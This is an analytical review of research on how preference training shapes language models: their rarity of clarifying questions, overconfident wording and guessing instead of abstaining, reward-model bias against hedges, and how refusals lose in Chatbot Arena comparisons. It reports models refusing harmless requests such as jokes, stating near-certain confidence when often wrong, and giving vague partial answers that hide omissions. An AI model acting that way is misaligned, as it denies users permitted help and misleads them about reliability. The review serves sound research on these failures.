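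Many papers suggest that models ask few clarifying questions because of how people rate answers, but they offer this as a guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi "speculate" that raters who see only one turn may prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" to clarifying questions. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues "conjecture" that single-turn ratings don't capture the value of a longer conversation. They also give a second possible cause, that raters and users may want different things.

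A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could show human raters an ambiguous request with two replies, one a good clarifying question and the other a good answer to the likeliest reading, and count the votes for each. They could then have other raters continue both conversations to the end before voting. The difference between the two results would measure how much single-turn rating undervalues the question. Neither research group ran this test, and no one else seems to have published one.

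The closest human experiments compare whole exchanges. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, most people preferred a clarifying question to a list of every possible answer. All three judges chose the question in 23 of the 100 cases and the list in 5. Those who favored the question found it concise and easy to use. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants talked for at least three minutes with each of two health chatbots, one of which asked for context, and then said which they would rather use. People in both studies knew or could see where the questions led, so the results don't show how often such questions would be preferred in ordinary comparison data.

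### What happens in real conversations

Simulated therapists are far from typical chatbot use. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied records of real use. They took about 55,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another the user. GPT-4o-mini labeled the messages.

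Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely to start a clarification than the users they were chatting with, and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages, and models did so in 2% of theirs. In MultiWOZ, the people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in 2% of their messages. The models therefore asked about as often as these human assistants did, though Shaikh and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly because the tasks differ.

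The evidence for a gap in follow-ups is stronger. Users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models tended to cover several possibilities at once, and 45% of their messages gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users then had to make corrections or rephrase their requests, which together made up about 23% of their messages to the models and 7% of their messages to human assistants.

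Trouble at the start of a conversation predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message was a correction or a rephrasing was 12% at the start and 30% right after another such message. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An early question might prevent some of these failures. But some requests may just be hard for the model, in which case both failures have the same cause and asking would not have helped.

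The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A quarter of them need no question, and the rest call for either a clarification or a follow-up. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right response 23% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three responses would score 33%, and never asking anything would score about 24%. The models almost never asked, so they were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time otherwise.

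How bad this is depends on whether the benchmark correctly identifies which messages need a question. Its labels come from a model trained to predict, from the opening message alone, whether the user will later have to correct, clarify or follow up. That model was only modestly better than chance on ordinary messages, although the benchmark uses only the cases where it was both correct and most confident. "I need to remove a heart" plainly needs a question, but some of the other labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many users would be happy with a list of common causes.

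### How often newer models ask

The models in both studies are now old, and more recent ones vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three agents office tasks with important details removed, along with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, GPT-5.2 first asked on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude 50%, by which time a wrong assumption could already have wasted much of the work done.

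All three companies train on comparisons, so the range in how often their models ask, from 0% to 52%, must come largely from something else or from differences in how they collect and use the comparisons. Training models to ask can raise the rate further. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked clarifying questions for 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed a good deal in how well they chose when to ask.

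A model that asks no clarifying questions may still have noticed that a request is missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write long research reports, distinguishes between agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing. Stating an assumption is often a sensible compromise, since the user can correct it and doesn't have to wait. It works less well when the assistant is about to do something hard to undo, such as deleting files.

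Counting questions can also overstate how often a model seeks clarification. In *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues compared human and model replies to posts on a Reddit forum. The humans' requests for information were typically short and stood alone, while the models often put theirs at the end of a long answer, in set phrases such as "Would you like to know more about...?" A model could ask many such questions and still answer every prompt by guessing what the user meant.

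### Does asking help, and what does it cost?

A clarifying question is useful when the request is unclear and the reply changes what the assistant does. Herlihy and colleagues estimated that over 23% of 600 sampled real requests lacked something important, and found that GPT-4 usually answered the incomplete ones directly. In their simulated recommendation tasks, prompting a chatbot to clarify gave users better results when requests were vague, but the advantage disappeared as requests became more complete.

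*CLAM* (2022) found that prompting an early GPT model to ask for clarification made it much more accurate on ambiguous trivia questions. On clear questions, always asking added a pointless turn and sometimes led the conversation off topic. The paper then reduced the credit for a correct answer whenever the model had asked about a clear question. The always-ask policy scored 53.5% under the lightest penalty and 40.4% under the heaviest. The value of asking therefore depends heavily on how much a needless turn annoys people, and a benchmark designer has to decide how much to penalize it.

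Newer work finds that agents often ask clarifying questions poorly. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks in a controlled way, GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. The simulated user would supply everything in the original instructions, but the agents still performed worse than they had with complete instructions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined coding agents that could question a simulated user before starting work. As the number of questions grew, results often leveled off or got worse, while the burden on the user kept rising. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes models for each unnecessary turn, and some that identified the user's intent reasonably often, such as Llama 4 Scout, fell far behind under that penalty.

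Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve this. In the 2023 experiments, Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use clarifications and follow-ups like a trained therapist, without overdoing it. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2%, but their timing matched the humans' no better than chance. Questions can also lead people to reveal private details that the assistant doesn't need.

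People don't seem to object to questions as such. Participants in a study by Zheng and colleagues were more satisfied after answering two questions, though the researchers had first picked the most relevant of three candidate questions for each decision. Participants who answered questions accepted 76% of correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the group that got no questions. They also accepted 52% of faulty recommendations, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about and 43% when it concerned something else, so being asked about a topic apparently made them less inclined to check it.

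### Other reasons why models rarely ask

Several influences earlier in training than preference comparisons also discourage clarifying questions. One is the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In UltraChat, the dataset that Shaikh and colleagues used for this step, only about 12% of the samples had an assistant reply containing a question. A model that learns to imitate such replies will learn to answer rather than ask. Llama's clarifications fell during SFT, which fits this explanation, although SFT had no detectable effect on how well the timing of Mistral's questions matched that of humans.

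Jung and colleagues offer further evidence that the effect depends on the model. They compared versions of three open models from different stages of training and counted requests for information and for confirmation. OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 asked fewer of these after tuning, while Llama 4 asked more. A version of OLMo 2 trained with SFT alone also asked less than the untuned model. The Llama 4 result would be hard to explain if comparisons always strongly suppressed questions.

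Developers also tend to improve what they measure, and most benchmarks give the model a complete request and grade one reply. Such benchmarks can miss large drops in performance when information arrives over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, all since superseded, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models guessed at missing details, produced a full solution too early and then kept relying on it when new information arrived. Asking first would have avoided some of these bad guesses. But a model that handles late information poorly will also benefit less from the replies to its questions, which may be part of why asking sometimes fails to help.

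*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and seven other models on the same 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. It scores both how well they clarify the requirements and whether the finished program works.

Models probably ask too few clarifying questions partly because they lack skill at noticing what is unclear. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared humans and models following building instructions in Minecraft. Humans hardly ever asked which object an instruction referred to, but they often asked when they were unsure what the task required. Models asked about objects more often than humans did, and about the task less often. They asked more questions, and more relevant ones, when they were allowed to reason before replying. If reasoning longer improves the questions without any change in the comparison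 data, raters' preferences can't have been the only obstacle.

### How much of the shortfall comes from comparisons?

The table from the 2023 experiments includes the same models before and after training on comparisons, so it allows a rough estimate of how much that training contributes to the shortfall in follow-ups. After DPO, Llama's follow-up rate was 16.7 points below the human supporters' rate. Of that gap, 12.3 points existed before any tuning, SFT added 0.4 and DPO added 4.0, so training on comparisons accounts for about 24%. The same calculation gives 20% for Llama with PPO and 34% for Mistral. These estimates cover only two small models from 2023 and one type of conversation.

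The estimated effect of preference training on clarifying questions is close to zero. DPO accounts for about a seventh of Llama's small shortfall, and the other two runs moved the rate toward the human level. Clarifying questions are so rare in these experiments that a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish comparable figures for how often a model asks before and after each stage of training.

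This evidence supports the theory less strongly than its popularity suggests, but preference training may do more harm by failing to teach models to ask questions than by suppressing them. A model that asks for clarification in half a percent of its messages can't ask much less often. If the candidate replies to an ambiguous request are all confident answers, raters can't choose a question. If a few questions do appear but lose slightly more often than they win, as in UltraFeedback, the data doesn't encourage the model to ask more. Comparing a model before and after training can't detect this failure. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on ordinary comparisons and once on comparisons that give a good question credit for the answer it leads to.

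## Does preference training make models hide their uncertainty?

Suppose again that a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, but can't tell beforehand which ones. It can mark every answer "70% sure" or every answer "certain." The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, penalizes each answer by the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

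| Label | Penalty on the 70 right answers | Penalty on the 30 wrong answers | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70% sure" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| "Certain" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

"70% sure" is the better policy because it has the lower average penalty. It still loses 70 of the 100 comparisons because a grader with an answer key prefers "certain" on every right answer. The penalty for "certain" is only 0.09 lower on each of the 70 right answers, but 0.51 higher on each of the 30 wrong ones.

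A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones learns this 70–30 split and scores "certain" about 0.85 points higher. The direct answer had the same lead in the folder case.

Putting more confidence levels in the dataset doesn't help. If an answer is more likely right than wrong, any higher level beats any lower one in most comparisons. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the dataset contains every level from 0% to 100%, evenly spread. "Certain" ranks first when the answer is right and last when it is wrong, for an average percentile of 70. "70% sure" ranks at the 70th percentile when the answer is right and the 30th when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. The Borda count favored the clarifying question once the dataset contained two vague replies, but here it still favors the overconfident label.

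Abstention has a similar problem. A grader who knows the correct answer prefers a right guess to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong guess, so guessing wins most comparisons whenever it is right more than half the time. But if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, guessing is worthwhile only when right more than 90% of the time.

### Hedges in early comparison data

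Real raters often don't know the answer, so the wording may sway them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to trace overconfident wording back to raters. In 2023, the researchers gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all since superseded. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, a statement of confidence, or both, 20% of answers contained emphatic wording such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

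To find out where this wording came from, the researchers searched four comparison datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Assuming no pair had hedges in both texts, hedged texts won about 47% of their comparisons with unhedged ones. Raters didn't favor emphatic wording either, which appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, and plain statements did slightly better than both.

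A 47% win rate is a small disadvantage, and the hedges may not have caused it. The hedged texts may have been less accurate, as the hedged exam answers were. If so, a rater who checked only the facts would also have rejected them more often.

The reward model trained on this data showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways to open an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. The 47% win rate in the data corresponds to a gap of only 0.12, about a fiftieth as large. RLHF with β = 1 would multiply the odds of a plain statement against a hedged one by about 360.

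The gap may exist partly because the datasets consist mostly of longer texts, where a single hedge matters little, while a hedge makes up most of a one-line answer about a capital. The test may also have exaggerated the gap. Zhou and colleagues describe the scored reply as an opening such as "I think it's," and an unfinished sentence might score badly whatever it expresses.

### What hedges are worth to the reader

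The same study measured how people respond to such wording, using a trivia game about little-known capitals played with an imaginary assistant. In one version, 25 people saw only the start of the assistant's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and hedged ones 10%, with "I think it's" in between at 44%. Readers evidently treat a plain statement as a confident one, so a model can mislead them just by leaving out its hedges.

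Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each, with full answers and feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking up the answer instead. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In the calibrated version, Marvin was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. In the other two versions, five of the first 20 answers broke this rule.

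| Marvin's wording | Players' accuracy in the first 20 rounds | Players' accuracy in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated throughout | 97% over all 50 rounds | 97% over all 50 rounds |
| Emphatic on five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more harm than confident errors at first, but players recovered completely once the wording improved. Players who had seen five confident errors still did worse than the other groups in the last 30 rounds, even though the wording again indicated perfectly which answers were right. They had also become slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

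These groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. The game also gave hedges the best possible chance to be useful, because players knew almost nothing about the questions and Marvin's calibrated wording was never wrong.

Hedges from real models are much less informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, without being asked to. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The models scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 means that wording gives no clue to correctness and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. When a question left out whom or what it was about, 52% of their answers were wrong, but they hedged those wrong answers only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete questions, a difference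 that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions stated what the model had assumed or mentioned the missing context.

Raters who discount such hedges are being fairly reasonable. The Brier example assumes that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right, and training away hedges does much less harm if they were barely informative. Comparisons could still do harm by failing to reward more informative hedges.

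### The same answer with and without a hedge

Real texts that differ in hedging also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a hedge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated it by giving reward models the same answer twice, once as "The answer is X" and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think." The questions came from four benchmarks covering arithmetic, academic subjects, trivia and mixed reasoning tasks. They tested five reward models: the top model on a leading ranking, three other recent ones, and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used.

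Ideally, a reward model would score the plain version of an answer higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. The table shows how often each model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version. It also shows how much less often each model scored a right answer above a plain wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher (range over four benchmarks) | Accuracy lost when the right answer had a hedge |
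|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |

The average loss was 22.6 points. The hedged version of a wrong answer usually scored higher than the plain version in only one of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, AllenAI's model on trivia. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one on just 26.5% of the arithmetic questions.

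This bias goes beyond the one in the Brier example. Comparisons by informed graders would teach a reward model to favor certainty when an answer is probably right and doubt when it is probably wrong, but the Skywork models favored certainty in both cases. When they had scored a wrong answer above the right one, the right answer was doubtful by their own scores. They still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version between 79% and 100% of the time.

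The bias also seems largely separate from how these models judge quality. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that distinguishes hedged from plain text, and subtracted it. The accuracy lost to a hedge then fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

OpenAssistant's model had the mildest bias of the five. It gave the plain version of a wrong answer the higher score 61% to 73% of the time, far below the 99.7% predicted from its scores on capital cities. This supports the suspicion that the earlier test exaggerated the gap.

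Attempts to correct a bias toward long answers may have made the newer models penalize hedges more. Older reward models tended to favor long answers, and the developers of the four newer ones chose their training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that the correction had gone too far. AllenAI's model scored a concise right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, but a wordy right answer only 56% of the time. OpenAssistant's model still favored wordy answers. A hedge adds words, so part of the penalty on hedges may be a penalty on length. Five models are too few to settle this, and among the newer four, the size of the hedging penalty doesn't closely match the size of the length penalty.

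A similar bias appears when confidence is expressed as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. A reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can also score answers, both consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers that the benchmark classes as the worse of a pair. Fein and colleagues ran a version with the labels low, medium and high. The correlation between the label each reward model scored highest and whether the answer was right ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

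These controlled tests all used reward models, so they show what the models learned but not whether human raters share the bias. A reward model could also learn to penalize hedges because hedged answers in its training data were more often wrong.

### Confidence before and after training

A biased reward model matters only if training passes the bias on to the assistant. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models at different stages of training and found that the base and SFT models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but that comparison didn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, so either could have caused it.

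Leng and colleagues report that models also state higher confidence after PPO or DPO, and that PPO makes calibration worse. But in their tests of Llama 3 8B, calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell after ordinary PPO in nine of 12 cases. The tests covered six sets of questions, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Both findings can be true because, as a rough calculation suggests, Llama's stated confidence rose in all 12 tests, but its accuracy usually rose more. The calculation assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Its calibration error then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to the error gives its average confidence.

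| Llama 3 8B, average of 12 tests | Accuracy | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55% | 94% |
| After ordinary PPO | 59% | 95% |
| After PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 59% | 99% |

Llama was already overconfident by about 39 points before preference training, and ordinary PPO raised its stated confidence by only one point. The PPO training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had few chances to reward high ones.

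The last row of the table comes from a run in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask the model for its confidence. The model claimed nearly full confidence in almost everything. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was right 44% of the time without step-by-step reasoning but claimed about 99% confidence. Calibration error was higher than before preference training in nine of the 12 tests. When Leng and colleagues kept these prompts but first retrained the reward model to favor low confidence on worse answers, calibration error fell in all six tests without step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that the reward model caused the rise. Mistral 7B, trained with a different reward model, showed the same effect more weakly, about two points in most tests without step-by-step reasoning.

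Besides asking a model to state its confidence as a number, researchers can look at the probability it gives each possible answer, or ask the same question many times and see how often the answer changes. Leng and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLHF makes the answer probabilities overconfident too, perhaps by concentrating them on fewer answers.

Under the e^(r/β) rule, preference training could hide a model's uncertainty even if raters are accurate. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and these match each answer's true chance of being right. If informed raters prefer A on 70% of such questions, the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(7/3). RLHF then raises the probability of A from 70% to about 84% with β = 1, and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. The model becomes more accurate because it gives the more likely answer more often, but asking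 it again no longer reveals its uncertainty.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested whether one of the biased reward models would make an assistant overconfident. They trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model whose accuracy fell 27.1 points when the right answer was hedged, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Ordinary RLHF did not change the assistant's stated confidence or its accuracy.

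Lamparth and colleagues then subtracted points for each extra token in the reply. The model's answers became shorter but also more confident, and it got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. They conclude that once the model could no longer earn reward through length, training pushed it to earn reward through confidence instead. The penalty may also have raised confidence directly, since dropping hedges shortens a reply.

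The result is a reason not to assume that every bias in a reward model reaches the assistant. But Meta had already tuned the starting model as an assistant, so it may have hedged little before this training. The result also suggests that NVIDIA's rule of breaking ties in favor of the shorter answer could make a model more confident even if no rater dislikes hedges.

### How often current models guess

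The best public evidence on leading commercial models concerns abstention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer. The rate is close to 100% for a model that always guesses when it lacks the answer and 0% for one that always admits it doesn't know.

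| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Source month (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% | September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

The September figures come from a post by Artificial Analysis (2026) on the release of GPT-6 Astra. The company published the October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and the November figure in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so small differences between months may not mean much.

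A model could reach a hallucination rate of 0% by never answering, so a low rate doesn't make a model the most useful one. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. A model with a rate of 4% would need about 68% accuracy to match that net score. If each wrong answer lost a model three points, Fable 5.2's score would drop to about 43 and the more cautious model's to about 64. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

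These rates also don't show whether a wrong answer came with a hedge. If a model replies "I'm not sure, but possibly 1874" and the year is wrong, the answer counts as wrong even though the model warned the reader. The rates also don't distinguish guesses from errors where the model had no sign that it was wrong.

### Do comparisons explain the differences?

The October and November rates range from 4% to 59%, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train on comparisons. As with clarifying questions, training on comparisons can't by itself explain such a range.

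Rates can also change quickly within one company. OpenAI's rate fell by 41 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Google's fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Raters' tastes probably didn't change that much between models. Whatever causes guessing, developers can apparently reduce it a lot when they try.

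How long a model reasons may also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort in the October post. If these are the same trained model on the same questions, preference comparisons can't explain the difference. The rate may be higher at high effort because a model that keeps working on a question it can't answer is more likely to arrive at something that looks like an answer.

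Benchmarks are another likely cause, because most give no credit for "I don't know" and don't penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that such grading encourages models and the companies that train them to attempt every question. Training rewards checked by a program have the same effect if they credit correct answers but don't penalize errors.

On questions that a model probably can't answer, correctness rewards encourage guessing more strongly than comparisons by informed graders do. If a program gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. When an informed grader compares guesses with abstentions, guessing wins most comparisons only if the guesses are right more than half of the time. Comparisons by raters who can't tell that an answer is false could encourage guessing as strongly as correctness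 rewards do.

The evidence that training on comparisons increases overconfidence is strongest for stated confidence, because Leng and colleagues changed the reward model and saw calibration change with it. The abstention figures for leading models come from finished products whose developers changed many things at once. To measure the effect of comparisons on guessing, a developer would have to publish how often the same model guesses instead of abstaining just before and just after preference training.

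## Do cautious refusals lose comparisons, and what follows?

A clarifying question, a hedge or an "I don't know" mainly protects the person who reads it, while a cautious refusal often protects people who don't rate the answer. That can mean one other person, or society at large if the request concerns something like a dangerous virus.

Suppose an assistant gets 100 requests for help unlocking a phone. Ninety-nine come from people who own the phone or have permission to open it, and one comes from a man who wants to spy on his former partner. Full instructions are worth 1 point to each person who asks, including him, but −500 points to his former partner. The assistant could instead give a partial answer that explains how to get help from the manufacturer with proof of purchase. That is worth 0.7 points to each legitimate user and nothing to him.

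| Reply | Each of 99 legitimate users | The man who wants to spy | His former partner | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | +1 | +1 | −500 | −4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

If the people who ask also do the rating, the full instructions beat the refusal in all 100 comparisons. In the folder case, the users who stood to lose their files cast 30% of the votes. Here the person with the most to lose has no vote, while the man who would harm her votes for the instructions. The refusal would still lose if we added other replies to the dataset or recorded how strongly raters feel, because every rater prefers the instructions.

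Even raters who care about everyone affected can get this wrong. If they know who sent each request, they prefer the instructions in the 99 legitimate cases, so the refusal loses 99 to 1. If they don't know who is asking, and consider the effect of giving the same reply to everyone who might send that request, they should choose the refusal every time. The guidance given to raters therefore matters as much as their goodwill.

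If one request in 100 is harmful, refusing does more good than giving full instructions only if the harm exceeds 100 points. If the man had a 90% chance of finding the same instructions elsewhere, answering would add only 50 points of expected harm, so refusing all 100 people would do more harm than good.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public site where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly labeled 88% of the replies held back for testing.

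The labels distinguish refusals, which give no real answer, from disclaimers, which mention a concern or limitation but still attempt the task. They also distinguish ethical reasons, such as safety or legality, from technical ones, such as lacking access to live data. Refusals that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical, and those that suggested an alternative still counted as refusals.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
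|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of their comparisons and technical refusals about 26%, far below the 47% for hedged texts in the OpenAssistant data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 14% win rate corresponds to a deficit of about 1.9 points.

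Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones even after Pasch controlled for the model, the length of the reply and how closely it matched the prompt. He suggests that users accept a technical limit as unavoidable but hear an ethical refusal as a judgment on them. Longer ethical refusals won more often, perhaps because they gave reasons or alternatives.

Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and the rest included requests for lighthearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. A model that refuses to tell a harmless joke should lose, so the 8% win rate doesn't measure how much raters undervalue caution. But even on prompts that the tool flagged as illicit, refusals lost 34% of comparisons and won 15%.

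People dislike refusals that admit ignorance, too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants rated correct answers, false answers and refusals based on a lack of knowledge. Unlike the informed graders described earlier, they had no answer key. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare. Participants did not trust a system's answers more when it sometimes refused.

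Losing a vote doesn't necessarily mean losing the user. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used chat logs to compare how often users sent another message after a model refused a prompt and after the same model answered a nearly identical prompt in another conversation. Refusals lowered that rate by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, and had no clear effect in the other six.

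Raw comparisons can exaggerate the disadvantage of refusing. For Koala, an older open model, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for prompt content, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. He notes that Pasch made no causal adjustment, but this matters less for the 4% win rate because both replies in each comparison answered the same prompt. Sending another message is also a poor sign of satisfaction. In one GPT-3.5 dataset, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

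### Partial answers and explained refusals

Ordinary users seem to rate replies by how well they serve the request, even when the request is harmful. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people innocent or harmful motives for asking the same questions. For example, a participant who asked for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to use against a group of people. Participants preferred full answers whichever motive they were assigned. They were playing a role, but the result fits the phone example, in which the would-be spy votes for the instructions.

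Among the more cautious replies, bare refusals got the worst ratings. Partial answers, which gave general information without details anyone could act on, had less than half the negative effect. Refusals with an explanation or a suggested alternative fell in between. In its 2026 review of earlier research, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* similarly reports that users found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones.

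The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague, with no indication that anything had been left out. They may have been popular partly because some users didn't notice the omissions. A developer who copied this style would lose fewer comparisons, but the model would be somewhat less honest.

Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. Unlike the participants, these models often scored partial answers lowest among the cautious replies, and several ranked bare refusals first when the prompt stated a harmful motive. But two of the reward models ranked full compliance first on harmful-looking requests regardless of the motive. So whether training suppresses refusals depends a good deal on which reward model the developer uses.

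### How developers keep models cautious

Developers can collect separate verdicts on helpfulness and harm, as Anthropic did. The reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness verdicts nearly always scored the safe reply higher on jailbreak prompts.

Training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness verdicts creates hidden context, because the model's input doesn't include which question the rater was answering. Suppose every helpfulness rater picks the full answer to a request and every harmlessness rater picks the refusal. If 60% of the verdicts are about helpfulness, the full answer scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher. RLHF with β = 0.1 would then reduce a model's refusal rate on that request from 50% to about 2%. If only 40% of the verdicts were about helpfulness, the refusal rate would instead rise to about 98%. The result would depend on the mix of labels,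 regardless of how serious the harm was.

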